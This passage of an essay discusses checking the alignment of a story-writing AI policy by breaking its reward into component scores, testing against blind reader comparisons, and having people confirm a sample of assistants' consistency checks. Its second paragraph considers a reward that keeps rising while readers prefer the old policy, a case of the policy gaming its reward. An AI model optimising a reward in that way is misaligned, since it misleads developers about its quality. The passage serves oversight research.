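Developers can benefit from checking the parts without reaching complete certainty. Leike and colleagues aim for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. For fiction, readers can test part of this claim directly by comparing complete stories from the old and new policies without knowing which policy wrote which. The components are most useful when readers prefer the old policy's stories.

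If readers begin to prefer the old policy while the reward keeps rising, the developer can use the component scores to decide where to look first. If none of the scores seems wrong, the problem may be the weights, how the qualities interact, or something the rubric omits. With a single score, the developer would know only that the reward no longer matched readers' preferences.

When readers and the total score disagree about which of two stories is better, the pair can suggest a new criterion. The developer can add it and check whether the new total predicts other readers' choices better. This can uncover omissions one at a time, but a period without disagreements might only mean that the policy hasn't yet written a story that would expose the next omission.

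Decomposition can also reduce how much people have to take on trust. At 12 hours a book, 1,200 hours is enough for 100 complete readings. If assistants have already compared the dates, names and physical details in different chapters, and people have confirmed a sample of that work, the readers don't need to look for contradictions, such as whether a character died eleven or twelve years ago. They can concentrate on whether the book is funny, whether the revelation works, and whether they would have finished it without being paid.
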